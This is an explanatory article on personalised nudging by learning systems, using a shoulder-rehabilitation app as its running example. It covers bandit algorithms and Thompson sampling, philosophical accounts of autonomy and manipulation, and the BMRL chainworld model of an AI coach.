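# Personalised nudging by machine-learning systems: ethics and safety

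## How a learning system personalises nudges

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that shifts behaviour without removing options or greatly changing their cost. The term comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose 2008 book *Nudge* suggests that a cafeteria manager put the fruit in front of the chocolate cake. Customers can still take the cake, but more of them take the fruit. But every customer sees the same display, including those who would have done better with a different nudge. *Personalized nudging* (Mills, 2020) treats this lack of precision as the problem that personalisation might solve. Personalised nudging uses data about each person to choose nudges for them, and a machine-learning system can make that choice.

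Suppose a physiotherapist has prescribed three months of daily exercises for a patient with an injured shoulder, and the patient has installed an app to help. The exercises are unpleasant and the benefit is a long way off. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) uses shoulder rehabilitation as its example of a "frictionful" task, one that needs sustained effort and gives little immediate gratification.

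An intervention is a single action by the app that is meant to change the patient's behaviour, such as a reminder, a badge, a suggested exercise or a guided activity in which the patient imagines having a working shoulder again. Most of these are nudges. A large cash payment for each session would be an intervention but not a nudge, because it changes what the patient stands to gain or lose. The app's policy is its rule for choosing interventions in different circumstances, for instance "send a reminder at six if the patient has not exercised yet, and otherwise do nothing". The reward is the number that the app's algorithm is designed to maximise, such as 1 if the patient does the exercises within an hour of the message and 0 if not.

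Disengagement can mean that a patient stops using the app or stops doing the exercises. A patient may delete the app and keep exercising, or may keep opening the app long after giving up the exercises. Only stopping the exercises harms the shoulder, but an app that records only its own use will detect only the deletion.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" for nudging that continuously adapts to data about the person. *‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2017) compares a speed hump with Google Maps navigation. Neither forces the driver to do anything. But the hump is the same for everyone, so it slows down ambulances as well as speeding cars. When a driver ignores a route suggested by Google Maps, it works out a new one from the car's new position. Yeung considers hypernudges far more powerful than static nudges, and a threat to autonomy.

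### The learning loop

An app can adapt to circumstances without learning. Health researchers call digital support that changes with a person's situation a "just-in-time adaptive intervention". *Key Concepts in Online Learning and Decision Making for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions* explains that experts typically write the decision rules in advance and don't change them once the app is in use. The six o'clock rule above is of this type. It responds to whether the patient has exercised today, but if this patient puts the children to bed at six, the rule will keep failing every evening. A learning system uses incoming data to revise the rule itself.

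A learning system personalises nudges in a loop. The app observes the person (the time, the day, whether there was a session yesterday) and chooses an intervention or does nothing. It then records the response and updates its estimates of what works in which situation before the next round. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

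LowSalt4Life 2, a trial in Michigan, used this loop in testing an app that helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. In *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the app's learning component. A round starts when the phone detects from its location that the participant has arrived at a grocery store or restaurant. The phone records the time of day, the time of the week, the weather, what the person seems to be doing and whether they have opened the app in the past week. The current policy uses this information to set the probability of sending a notification, and a random draw decides whether to send one. The reward is 1 if the participant opens the app within 30 minutes. The system updates the policy only at two months and four months, partly because each participant produces only two to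 four rounds a week and partly because updating takes a lot of computation.

The researchers wanted people to eat less salt, but no sensor could measure that in the moment, and asking participants each time would have been a burden. They used opening the app as a proxy instead. Gonzalez and colleagues point out that this proxy can fail, because a participant who has learned to pick low-salt food may no longer need the app. The algorithm would then record a failure and might send fewer reminders than the researchers would like. They accepted this, since people tire of notifications anyway. Every system of this kind learns whatever raises the reward, so somebody has to decide how well the reward represents the goal.

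### Contextual bandits and Thompson sampling

LowSalt4Life 2 used a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning that picks one action at a time based on the current circumstances and learns from the result. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts must divide the coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might turn out better. Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*, call the first use exploiting and the second exploring. They define regret as the difference between the reward from choosing the best option every time and the reward actually collected.

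Suppose the shoulder app can send message A, which is about progress ("You can lift your arm higher than last week"), or message B, a plain reminder. If the app always sends the message with the better record, early luck can lead it to a bad choice. If A happens to work on the first two days, the app may never try B, even if B would work better.

Thompson sampling avoids this by choosing each option with a probability equal to its current estimated chance of being the best. The method dates from 1933 and was meant for dividing patients between treatments in clinical trials. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes the version for outcomes that either succeed or fail. For each message, the app keeps a count of successes, α, and a count of failures, β. Both start at 1, and each outcome adds 1 to the matching count. The two counts define a probability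 curve (a beta distribution) over the message's true success rate. The curve has a mean of α/(α+β) and narrows as the counts grow. Each day the app draws one number at random from A's curve and one from B's, and sends the message with the higher number.

Suppose that after twenty days A has worked on 4 days out of 10 and B on 3 out of 10. The counts are then (5, 7) for A and (4, 8) for B. A draw from A's curve beats a draw from B's about 67% of the time, so the system sends A on roughly two days in three and B on the rest. If each had been sent a hundred times with the same success rates, giving 40 successes for A and 30 for B, A's share would rise to about 93%. The system explores less as the evidence builds up, so nobody has to set a date for exploration to end.

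Thompson sampling also focuses its exploration on options that could still prove best. In an example from Russo and colleagues, two options have each been tried a thousand times, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third has been tried only a handful of times. Thompson sampling picks the first option 82% of the time, the third 18% of the time, and the second almost never, because a thousand tries have shown it to be worse than the first.

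"Contextual" means that the estimates depend on the situation. Message A may work in the morning but not in the evening. Each added fact about the situation makes the policy more specific but divides the data further. Five yes-or-no facts already give 32 situations. A basic bandit optimises only for the next response, so it does not account for a reminder that works today but leaves the patient a little more tired of reminders next week.

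### Why speed matters

How long would it take to find out which message is better for this one patient? Suppose that B truly works 30% of the time and A 40%. Medical researchers have a standard formula for the number of observations that such a comparison needs, and Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives it as

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

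where n is the number of observations for each message and p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value z₁ = 1.96 fixes the chance of declaring a difference where none exists at 5%, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist. With 30% and 40% the answer is about 353 sendings of each message, or some 700 in all. At one message a day that is nearly two years. At the pace of LowSalt4Life 2, with two to four occasions a week, it would be somewhere between three and seven years. A bigger difference is much easier to find: for 30% against 50%, Gan arrives at 93 observations per group, about six months of daily messages. The patient's programme lasts three months.

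This overstates the difficulty in one way, because a bandit acts before the evidence is conclusive, and its early mistakes can be minor. If it sends the weaker message on one day in three, this patient misses about one more session a month. The app may be of some use long before anyone could say with confidence which message works.

In other ways the calculation is too optimistic. It assumes two messages, when a real app may have dozens, and it assumes that success rates stay constant, which they generally don't. Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *IntelligentPooling*, note that a user who is excited by the messages at first may lose interest within a few weeks. This is habituation, the weakening of an intervention's effect with repetition. The system also can't experiment freely, because people who get too many messages start to ignore them or delete the app. Nofshin and colleagues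 put the number of interactions available in such tasks at tens to hundreds, while learning algorithms in robotics often need thousands. A system that starts from nothing and relies on one person's data therefore can't achieve rapid personalisation, which means learning what works for that person before they give up. To do that, a system has to borrow data from other people or assume a structure for behaviour.

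Borrowing is easy to picture with the counts. If earlier patients responded to message A 40% of the time, the designer can start A at (8, 12) instead of (1, 1), as if the new patient had already supplied 18 observations (7 successes and 11 failures). Ten failures in a row would then lower the estimate from 40% to 27%. Starting from (1, 1), they would push it down to 8%. The open question is how much weight the other patients deserve. Tomkins and colleagues describe two extremes: a separate algorithm for each user, which learns slowly, and one algorithm for everybody, which learns fast but serves unusual people badly. Their own method gives each user a set of weights

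wᵢ = w_pop + uᵢ

in which w_pop is common to the whole population and uᵢ is user i's departure from it. The data determine how large the departures tend to be. Where users respond alike, the algorithm leans on the group, and where they differ it leans on the individual. In a simulation built from data on a real health app, this produced 26% less regret than the best existing approach. LowSalt4Life 2 pooled its participants in a similar way. Rahmani (2026), in *Personalized Digital Health Modeling with Adaptive Support Users*, also makes use of people who are unlike the person in question, to suppress misleading correlations, and reports about 25% lower error where personal data are scarce. That work predicts health measurements, though, and does not choose interventions.

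Assuming a structure means deciding beforehand what kind of thing the patient's behaviour is, so that only a few numbers remain to be learned. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, suppose that each patient has a capacity for engagement, x, that changes from day to day:

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + b·uₜ + c·dₜ + noise

Here uₜ is 1 if the app recommends the exercises on day t, and dₜ is 1 if the patient does them. The number a is the share of today's capacity that carries over to tomorrow. If b is negative, the recommendation is a burden even when the patient ignores it. If c is positive, exercising builds a habit, and if it is negative, exercising wears the patient out. The higher x is, the more likely the patient is to follow the next recommendation. When there is only one kind of recommendation, the model describes a patient with these three numbers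 and a fourth for how readily the patient accepts it. An algorithm can use them to plan ahead, for example by recommending less today so that the patient doesn't give up next week. On simulated patients, short-sighted rules did well enough for some types, while planning ahead made a large difference for others. This approach relies on a strong assumption by Pulick and colleagues, that the patient's answers to daily questions reveal x completely. Nofshin and colleagues make a different assumption, that the patient plans ahead and weighs the burden of exercise now against a healthy shoulder later.

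### What the system adapts, and for whom

Systems can personalise nudges in different ways. The shoulder app might learn whether a badge or a message about progress suits the patient better. It might learn when to intervene, as in LowSalt4Life 2, where the algorithm decided only whether to send a notification on a given occasion. Or it might include a chatbot that composes new messages for each patient. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (2026) describes treatment systems that adapt content, timing and mode of delivery together, and warns of overfitting, which is mistaking chance patterns in a person's data for lasting ones.

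The chatbot fits the learning loop least well because it may never produce the same sentence twice. The app can count the successes of two fixed messages, but a chatbot has to learn about something more general, such as which tone or type of argument works. Nallur, Renaud and Gudkov (2024), in *Nudging Using Autonomous Agents*, suggest that a chatbot could vary the speed and content of its replies to exploit a particular user's biases, and that a smartphone holds enough data to work out "with a high degree of accuracy" which nudge will work on its owner. Their position paper does not test this claim, and the arithmetic above gives reason to doubt that a system would reach such accuracy quickly.

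Mills adds a distinction that matters more for ethics, between personalising the method of nudging and personalising the choice that the nudge favours. Two patients who both need to exercise may respond to different messages, but a third may have an inflamed joint, and the app should nudge that patient to rest. Personalising the choice therefore requires someone to decide what each patient should do.

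That somebody may be the patient, who states a goal and uses the app to keep to it. Švihrová and colleagues recommend that health apps let users set personal goals and choose the type of activity and the timing of reminders. The goal may instead come from a benevolent planner, such as a health service that wants patients to recover but has its own view of what recovery requires, which a given patient may not share. Or it may come from a company. A firm that sells subscriptions to the shoulder app has some interest in patients' recovery, but it earns its money from renewals and loses revenue when a patient recovers early and cancels. Nallur and colleagues note that Thaler and Sunstein meant nudges to serve the person nudged, and that others will use them for purposes that person would not agree with. Nothing in the learning loop prevents this. A programmer can turn an app that promotes exercise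 into one that promotes renewals just by changing the reward, and the patient might notice no difference in the messages for weeks.

Systems of this kind raise four questions. The first is whether a well-timed message helps the patient carry out a decision or makes part of the decision for them. This is a question about autonomy, a person's capacity to decide and act on their own reasons and values. The second is when a message that works because it fits one person's weak spot becomes manipulative. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's own decision-making, though philosophers disagree about exactly what makes influence manipulative. The third is whether learning and repeated messages drive people away from the app or from the exercises, and whether the system can distinguish the two. The fourth is about interpretability, or whether anyone can state the reason for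 an intervention in terms that the patient or the physiotherapist could check. That is easy with two messages and four counts, but harder with pooled data from thousands of strangers or a chatbot that writes its own messages.

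## Arguments about autonomy and manipulation

Whether a well-timed message respects a patient's autonomy depends partly on what autonomy requires. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) follows a common division of autonomy into competency and authenticity. Competency means being able to think a choice through, form an intention and act on it. A patient too groggy from painkillers to think about the exercises falls short on this. Authenticity means that people would endorse their motives as their own if they reflected on them, though they need not reflect every time. A patient lacks it if they exercise out of a vague dread of disappointing the app and would be embarrassed to discover that motive.

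### What changes when a nudge learns

Yeung draws on the theory of regulation to argue for treating hypernudges separately. Any system for controlling behaviour has to gather information, set a standard and change what people do. An engineer sets the standard for a speed hump once, and the hump gathers no information. A data-driven nudge performs all three tasks in a continuous loop, so the standard keeps changing. The system adapts to the person, sends data back to the operator, who can use it for something else, and adjusts the choices it offers everyone to trends in the population. A patient who ignores an evening reminder therefore changes their own next reminder, adds to the operator's records and slightly changes the reminders other people get. Susser makes a similar point in *Invisible Influence* (2019) by asking what would happen if someone rearranged the food in Thaler and Sunstein's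 cafeteria for each customer.

Yeung argues that scale and secrecy strengthen the usual objections to nudging: the nudger may have bad motives, the nudge may exploit weaknesses in people's reasoning, and outsiders can't see how it works. A speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time, while a single change by Facebook can reach millions of people, who know far less about the company than it knows about them. Trade secrecy protects the software that steers them. One of Yeung's examples is an experiment in which Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether emotions spread between people.

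This argument better supports the claim that hypernudges differ in structure from ordinary nudges than the claim that they are more powerful. Yeung infers their power from how companies build them, and Vold and Whittlestone, who share the worry, described the evidence on effectiveness as mixed in *Privacy, Autonomy, and Personalised targeting* (2019). But the structural difference matters even if the effects are small. Residents can inspect a speed hump and complain to the council about it, but nobody can inspect the message a particular patient will get next Thursday, because the system has not chosen it yet.

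Yeung thinks that consent, at least in the usual form of accepting terms and conditions, does not resolve concerns about autonomy and manipulation. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy would take a person 244 hours a year. A notice detailed enough to inform people overwhelms them, a short one leaves out what they need, and companies often don't yet know what they will do with the data. Agreeing to share data also doesn't mean agreeing to be deceived. Yeung imagines a sign at a cafeteria door explaining that the healthy food is at the front because many customers want to eat better. The sign might remove the secrecy, especially if customers can eat elsewhere, but Yeung expects it to weaken the nudge as well. Yeung also considers "second-order consent", in which people agree in advance to a kind of concealment without being told about each instance. A patient could consent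 in this way to an app that chooses when to prompt them, but hardly anybody reads the notices on which such consent would depend.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as deliberate, hidden influence that works by finding and exploiting weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Influence is hidden if people are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking themselves what was affecting their decision. Persuasion and coercion are open, since someone who offers arguments or makes threats does not hide the influence. Deception is one kind of manipulation, because causing a false belief is one way to hide an influence.

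Their argument that manipulation harms people runs roughly as follows:

1. Autonomous people decide for reasons that they can recognise and would endorse.
2. They can take an influence into account only if they can notice it.
3. Manipulation works through influences that its target cannot easily notice.
4. Manipulation therefore damages the target's autonomy, whatever the outcome of the decision.

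Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that manipulation harms people whatever the outcome, because it harms their process of deciding. This matters for health apps because the harm occurs even when people are manipulated towards goals they have chosen themselves. They imagine someone whose lifelong bad habit vanishes one day for no apparent reason. This person would be happy, but perhaps also confused and suspicious. Manipulation could still be justified, for example if it were the only way to save a life, though they expect such cases to be rare.

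Not every nudge meets the definition of manipulation. A nutrition label doesn't, because it is in plain view and helps people think. Putting healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative, since it works outside awareness and relies on a bias. The paper's closest example to a health app is about the timing of adverts. A psychiatrist could advertise on a health website to people looking for a doctor without manipulating anyone. It would be manipulation to show the adverts only to people who seemed depressed, and only at the hours when they probably felt worst.

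Vold and Whittlestone adopt much the same definition and argue that personalisation makes manipulation more likely. A campaign addressing a large crowd has to mention many of its candidate's policies, but a message to one voter can mention only those that the voter will like. A voter who doesn't know about the tailoring will take the selection for a fair picture of the candidate. The shoulder app could mislead patients in a similar way without making a false statement. If it sends a patient only good news because he responds well to it, he may come to believe that his shoulder is healing faster than it is.

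### Manipulation as indifference to reasons

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In one of Klenk's examples, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, an employee competing for promotion with a recovering alcoholic drinks in front of her and offers her drinks, without hiding why. In a digital example, a marketing expert with no plans for children sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She begins to have doubts, even though she knows exactly how the targeting works.

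Klenk also objects that, if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it. Whether a car salesman manipulates a customer would then depend on how alert the customer is, and the natural remedy would be to educate customers instead of restraining salesmen. This objection is only partly fair to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum. They say that manipulation succeeds only when the target is unaware of it, but they also treat the attempt at concealment as central, so a salesman whose trick fails has still tried to manipulate. The baby adverts are a harder case for them, because the influence works on someone who understands it. They could reply that she fails to notice what the adverts do to her feelings, which may be true, but that reply uses "hidden" in a very broad sense.

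Klenk defines manipulators as people who try to get someone to do, think or feel something, and who choose their method without regard to whether it reveals to that person any reasons to do so. Influence can therefore be manipulative even when there are excellent reasons for what it encourages, if the aim of revealing them played no part in the choice of method. Klenk's test for the notifications of a meditation app such as Headspace is whether the designers would have chosen them even if they had revealed no reason to meditate. If so, perhaps because the notifications keep people using the app, they are manipulative by this definition.

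Klenk first described manipulation as "careless" influence. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, changed the word to "indifferent", because schemers often take great care. The later version also does not require human intention. Influence is manipulative if it has a function, such as keeping people watching videos, and the aim of revealing reasons to them does not explain what the system shows them. Even good arguments can therefore be manipulative. Klenk borrows the example of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks these will win the election.

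The shoulder app can be a little like this politician. Its bandit sends the message "You can lift your arm higher than last week" because that message has a better success rate than the plain reminder. The message gives the patient a true reason to continue, but the algorithm would have sent a row of smiling faces instead if those had scored higher. On a strict reading, every system that selects messages purely by success rate is manipulative. A designer could avoid this, at least in part, by letting the system choose only among messages that state true reasons. A concern for reasons would then explain which messages are available, though not which one the app sends each day. Klenk acknowledges the danger of defining manipulation too broadly. Calling all these systems manipulative is less alarming than it sounds, because Klenk does not use the word as a term of condemnation and suspects that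 manipulation is often permissible, as when parents deal with young children.

### The case for personalised nudges

Sunstein (2012), in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, offers a detailed defence of personalisation. It concerns defaults, meaning what happens if a person does nothing, but most of it carries over to other nudges:

1. Choices always come in some form or other, and the form affects what people choose.
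2. People differ, so a uniform default suits some of them badly.
3. Making everyone choose everything costs time and attention, and leads to mistakes in unfamiliar matters.
4. A personalised default can suit each person without demanding anything of them.
5. So a personalised default is better than a uniform one, and often better than a compulsory choice, provided that it is accurate, that those who set it are trustworthy and that people can opt out.

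Defaults can have a very large effect. In Germany, where people have to sign up as organ donors, about 12% consent. In Austria, where the law presumes consent unless people object, the figure is 99.9%. Sunstein also discusses the burden of choosing, quoting the economist Esther Duflo, who observes that richer people need to take less responsibility for their lives because others have already made many decisions for them. Sunstein compares personalised defaults to spouses who order for each other in restaurants.

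Mills argues that personalisation need not involve big data. Mills also writes in *The Future of Nudging Will Be Personal*, an article in Behavioral Scientist, that the best option for some people may be no nudge. An example would be a patient who exercises anyway and finds reminders insulting.

Defenders of personalised defaults acknowledge that they require personal data and teach people nothing about the choices they never have to make. Mills also worries about what happens to laws and social experiences that everyone now shares. Sunstein claimed in a draft that personalised defaults have "almost all" the advantages of active choosing, but weakened this to "most (not all)" in the published version, *Deciding by Default*. Both versions assume that the people in charge are trustworthy. Sunstein once accepted a free three-month subscription to several magazines from a credit card company,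 and many years later he was still paying full price for magazines he didn't like. He accepts that automatic enrolment can count as manipulation if people aren't clearly told about it.

The first premise also supports a weaker conclusion than it may seem to. An app that sends reminders has to send them at some hour, and any hour will suit some patients better than others, but this does not require anyone to predict when each patient is least able to refuse.

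### Better off "as judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein's standard is that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves", which rules out nudgers who put their own values in place of other people's. Applying this standard requires finding out how people judge, and Reijula and Hertwig (2020), in *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect*, explain why that is difficult. Many economists infer preferences from behaviour, but nudging starts from the finding that behaviour is partly impulse, inertia and error. To recover people's true preferences from what they do, a nudger would have to subtract the errors, and recognising the errors would require already knowing the preferences.

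An experiment by Sunstein shows how strongly a default can affect the value people place on something. He asked roughly 75 law students to imagine a job with two weeks' holiday and say how much salary they would give up for two more weeks. The median answer was $6,000. He told a similar group that the law already gave them the extra two weeks, and asked how much additional salary they would want for giving them up. The median was $13,000. The answers don't show which figure is the true value of the extra holiday.

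Another problem is that a machine-learning app collects its evidence about users while it is nudging them. If a patient exercises after eight reminders out of ten, the record does not show whether the patient wanted to exercise or just wanted the reminders to stop.

One solution would be to favour people's long-term goals. Reijula and Hertwig describe a diner who decides in advance to skip dessert, eats it when it arrives and regrets it afterwards. Most people would probably side with the earlier decision. But another diner may love sweets and accept the extra weight, and an observer who sees only that both ate dessert can't tell them apart. Nor is more self-control always better, as misers and people with anorexia show. Reijula and Hertwig do think that failures of self-control cause more suffering than excesses of it, which is a reason to favour long-term goals in general but doesn't settle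 the case of a particular patient. Someone who skips Thursday's shoulder exercises may have lacked the willpower, or may have decided that the shoulder is good enough now and that they would rather spend the evening with their children. An app that counts sessions records a failure either way. Asking the patient may not reveal a single true preference, but it lets the patient change the goal.

Holmen (2023), in *Is it getting too personal?*, disputes Herschel and Miori's claim that algorithms which select content by people's projected preferences presume their will without their explicit consent. He gives the example of a shop assistant who remembers that a regular customer always buys laced shoes. When the customer chooses a pair that comes without laces, the assistant brings out a selection of laces. The assistant has predicted a preference without permission but has done nothing wrong,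 and Holmen sees no good reason to judge an algorithm's predictions differently. He is also unconvinced that personalised adverts reduce people's options. A customer who sees an advert for one shampoo is still free to buy another, and the advert may show them a product they didn't know about.

The shoelace example shows that prediction alone does not require consent. But the shop assistant learned from purchases made in the same shop, acted in plain view and predicted what the customer would like. An app that uses sleep and location data to predict when a patient will be too tired to resist differs in all three respects. Even if the prediction itself needs no consent, there is still a case for asking the patient before the app collects the data and before it acts on the prediction.

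### Three versions of the exercise app

Suppose the shoulder app comes in three versions. In the open version, the patient has set the goal of completing the three-month programme, and every message includes its reason, such as "You asked for a reminder if you hadn't exercised by six". The timed version has the same goal and messages, but an undisclosed model picks the moments when the patient is least likely to resist, for instance after a bad night. In the switched version, the operator has changed the reward from completed sessions to renewed subscriptions without telling the patient. The table applies four tests to these versions; the consent test represents Yeung's position.

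| Test | Open version | Timed version | Switched version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence that exploits weaknesses | Not manipulative | Manipulative, even though the goal is the patient's own | Manipulative if the hidden aim works through the patient's weaknesses |
| Indifference to reasons | Depends on why the designers chose these messages | Manipulative in its timing | Manipulative if only renewals guide the messages |
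| Meaningful consent | Acceptable if the patient understands the app | Unacceptable without specific consent | Unacceptable |
| Better off "as judged by themselves" | Acceptable while the patient still holds the goal | Acceptable if the patient is glad of the result | Acceptable only if renewing happens to serve the patient |

The timed version is the most disputed. A patient who wants a working shoulder and gets one has no ground for complaint by Thaler and Sunstein's standard. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum consider this well-meant manipulation, which still harms the patient. But they distinguish nudges that exploit a weakness from nudges that correct one, so much depends on what sort of weakness the model detects. A reminder sent when the patient's resolve to exercise is about to give way may correct a weakness, and it would then be hidden but not clearly manipulative. The reminder exploits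 a weakness if the model detects that the patient is too worn out to argue.

If the operator explains the timing and the patient understands it, the influence is no longer hidden. The patient can allow for it, and on the hidden-influence account the manipulation is over. Yeung could perhaps accept the arrangement as second-order consent. On Klenk's account, the patient is still being manipulated, because the operator still chooses the moment purely for its effect. The patient is in the same position as the marketing expert with her baby adverts. The two definitions therefore lead to different designs. A clear notice may be enough if the problem is concealment, but if the problem is indifference, the designer has to choose other moments, such as when the patient has time to think about the message.

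The switched version looks like the worst of the three, but it is hard to say why on Klenk's definition. If the algorithm picked messages purely by success rate before the switch, its selection was already just as indifferent to reasons as it is afterwards. The operator did wrong by breaking an understanding with the patient about what the app is for.

Susser reports a milder case that Sax and colleagues had studied in a real product, Garmin's fitness app. When a user took fewer steps than usual, the app showed a graph of the decline alongside ten healthy work habits, one of which was a disguised advert for a $40 sleep programme. Concealment explains well what is wrong here, because the user could not easily tell that the health advice also served a commercial aim. By Thaler and Sunstein's standard, a user who bought the programme and slept better would have no grounds for complaint.

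Choosing between the definitions may be unnecessary. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), point out that a practice can be manipulative without being immoral. They also describe the philosopher Anne Barnhill's proposal to ask what concern people are expressing when they call something manipulative. With the timed version, the concern is that the patient can't weigh an influence, and a notice may help. With the switched version, the concern is that the app no longer serves the patient's interests, which calls for a rule about who may change the reward. Lawmakers do have to settle on a definition, but it need not match any of the philosophers'.

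### Choosing one's own nudges

Reijula and Hertwig would avoid much of this dispute by having people nudge themselves. Policy makers would explain how nudges work, and people would decide which to use in their own surroundings. For example, they might keep medication next to the toothbrush, or chocolate spread in the fridge, where it gets too hard to eat right away. Someone who wants to exercise more could appoint a colleague as referee and agree to wear a rival football team's shirt for a day if they give up. The model is Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast after Circe warned him about the Sirens. No outsider with better information or other motives is involved, and self-nudgers decide how hard the nudge will be to undo.

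A patient could set up the shoulder app in this spirit by allowing messages about progress, forbidding appeals to guilt and deciding whether the app may use sleep data. Calboli's *Personalized transparency in digital nudging* explores personalising safeguards as well as nudges, and the app could similarly adapt its explanations to the patient. This would still be only partly self-nudging, because the patient would approve a dozen kinds of message and a learning system would choose among them each day. People who put the chocolate spread in the fridge, by contrast, know what will happen tomorrow.

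Self-nudging also takes effort, and the patients who most need help with their exercises may be the least inclined to spend time on the settings. Reijula and Hertwig present their examples as illustrations rather than tested interventions, and note that some nudges, such as priming, are hard to use on oneself.

Self-nudging does not remove the conflict between present and long-term wishes either. A patient who sets up the app in January is favouring their long-term wishes over those they will have when they are tired in March. Reijula and Hertwig admit that no self-nudge is perfectly neutral between such wishes, and that avid self-nudgers may become less spontaneous. Odysseus had good reason to tell his crew to ignore his later orders, since the Sirens would have killed him, but a patient who asks the app in week eight to stop sending reminders may simply have changed their mind. If the app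 keeps sending them anyway, this is no longer self-nudging.

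## A mathematical model of an AI coach and a person who may quit

Nofshin and colleagues treat a patient who wants a working shoulder but keeps skipping the exercises as a rational planner whose decisions rest on numbers that lead away from the goal. In their framework, Behavior Model Reinforcement Learning (BMRL), the person decides at each step whether to make an effort, and an AI coach decides whether to change one of those numbers. The model is small enough to work through by hand, including the points at which the coach stops intervening.

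### Two planners

BMRL describes both planners with Markov decision processes, which model choice over time using states, actions, the chances that an action leads from one state to another, rewards, and a discount factor. The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. A reward of 10 that is two steps away is worth 8.1 now if γ is 0.9, but only 0.9 if γ is 0.3.

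For the shoulder patient, the state is how far the joint has recovered. The two final states are the goal (a working shoulder) and disengagement (quitting). The patient follows the policy with the largest total discounted reward. Nofshin and colleagues call the patient's decision process "maladapted" if that policy doesn't lead to the goal. This can happen because γ is so low that recovery hardly counts, or because the exercises are very unpleasant. The patient plans subconsciously, so they may not know what is holding them back, and knowing might not be enough to change it.

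At each step the coach can raise γ, lower the burden of effort or do nothing. The guided activity in which the patient imagines having a working shoulder is meant to raise γ, and a badge is meant to lower the burden. Either effect lasts for only one step. The coach receives a reward when the patient reaches the goal, a penalty when the patient quits and a small penalty for every intervention. It can observe the patient's progress and actions but has to infer γ and the burden from them.

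### The chainworld

Nofshin and colleagues propose that the coach use a very simple model of the person, called a chainworld. Its states form a line from no progress to the goal. A patient who makes the effort incurs a burden, r_b, which is a negative number, and moves one step closer to the goal with probability p. Otherwise the patient stays put. A patient who skips the effort avoids this burden but may slip back a step, which is unpleasant, or quit. Patients never quit on a day when they make the effort. Reaching the goal brings a reward, r_g, and quitting brings another, r_d. Eleven numbers completely describe a person in this model, including how strongly that person responds to each kind of intervention.

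The value of pursuing the goal follows from a short calculation. Suppose the patient is one step away and will keep trying until an effort succeeds. The value of this plan, V₁, is the cost of today's effort plus the discounted value of tomorrow, when the patient will either have reached the goal or be in the same position again:

V₁ = r_b + γ[p·r_g + (1 − p)·V₁]

Solving for V₁ gives (r_b + γp·r_g)/z, where z = 1 − γ(1 − p). The calculation for two steps away is the same, with V₁ in place of r_g. Repeating it for k steps gives

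V = r_g(γp/z)ᵏ + r_b(1 − (γp/z)ᵏ)/(1 − γ)

The first term is the value of the goal, which is lower the more steps remain. The second is the discounted burden of all the effort needed to reach it. A similar formula gives the value of giving up, which combines the reward for quitting with the displeasure of losing progress. The patient makes the effort if pursuing the goal has a higher value than giving up.

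### A worked example

Suppose every effort succeeds (p = 1, so z = 1), the goal is worth 10, each effort costs 1 and γ is 0.3. For simplicity, the patient has no chance of dropping out or losing progress, so giving up is worth 0. The coach can raise γ to 0.5 or halve the cost of effort.

One step from the goal, the patient makes an effort of 1 now for a reward worth 3 today, so the value is +2. Two steps away, the reward is worth only 0.9 today and the two efforts total 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, so the value is −0.4. The table shows the values with and without help.

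| Steps left | No help | γ raised to 0.5 | Effort halved | Coach's best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.00 | +4.00 | +2.50 | None, because the patient acts anyway |
| 2 | −0.40 | +1.00 | +0.25 | The cheaper of the two |
| 3 | −1.12 | −0.50 | −0.43 | None, because neither is enough |

The coach's policy has three windows. When the patient is far from the goal, no intervention is enough to make them act. Closer to the goal, an intervention is enough, and closer still, the patient acts without one.

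The intervention windows differ from person to person. Nofshin and colleagues give the example of two very short-sighted people, both with a γ of 0.1. One finds the effort hard (a burden of −2), and the coach intervenes only at the last step before the goal. The other finds it easy (−0.3), and the coach intervenes from the start but not at the last step. A coach that treated them alike would send one of them messages that don't help or fail to intervene when the other needs it.

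### When the simple model is enough

Real patients are more complicated than this, but two theorems give conditions under which the complications don't matter. According to the first, the coach's best policy for any chainworld patient has these three windows, although some may be empty. This is because if the goal is worth pursuing from one state, it is also worth pursuing from every state closer to it. Each patient therefore has a single tipping point, and an intervention works if it moves that point behind the patient's current state. If interventions are expensive, the middle window can start later, because the best policy withholds even help that would work until the patient is close enough to the goal to justify the cost.

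The second theorem is the converse. If the coach's best policy for a model of a patient has three windows, however complicated the model, then the same policy is also best for some chainworld patient. A coach that plans with that chainworld therefore loses nothing, even if the real patient behaves differently from the imaginary one.

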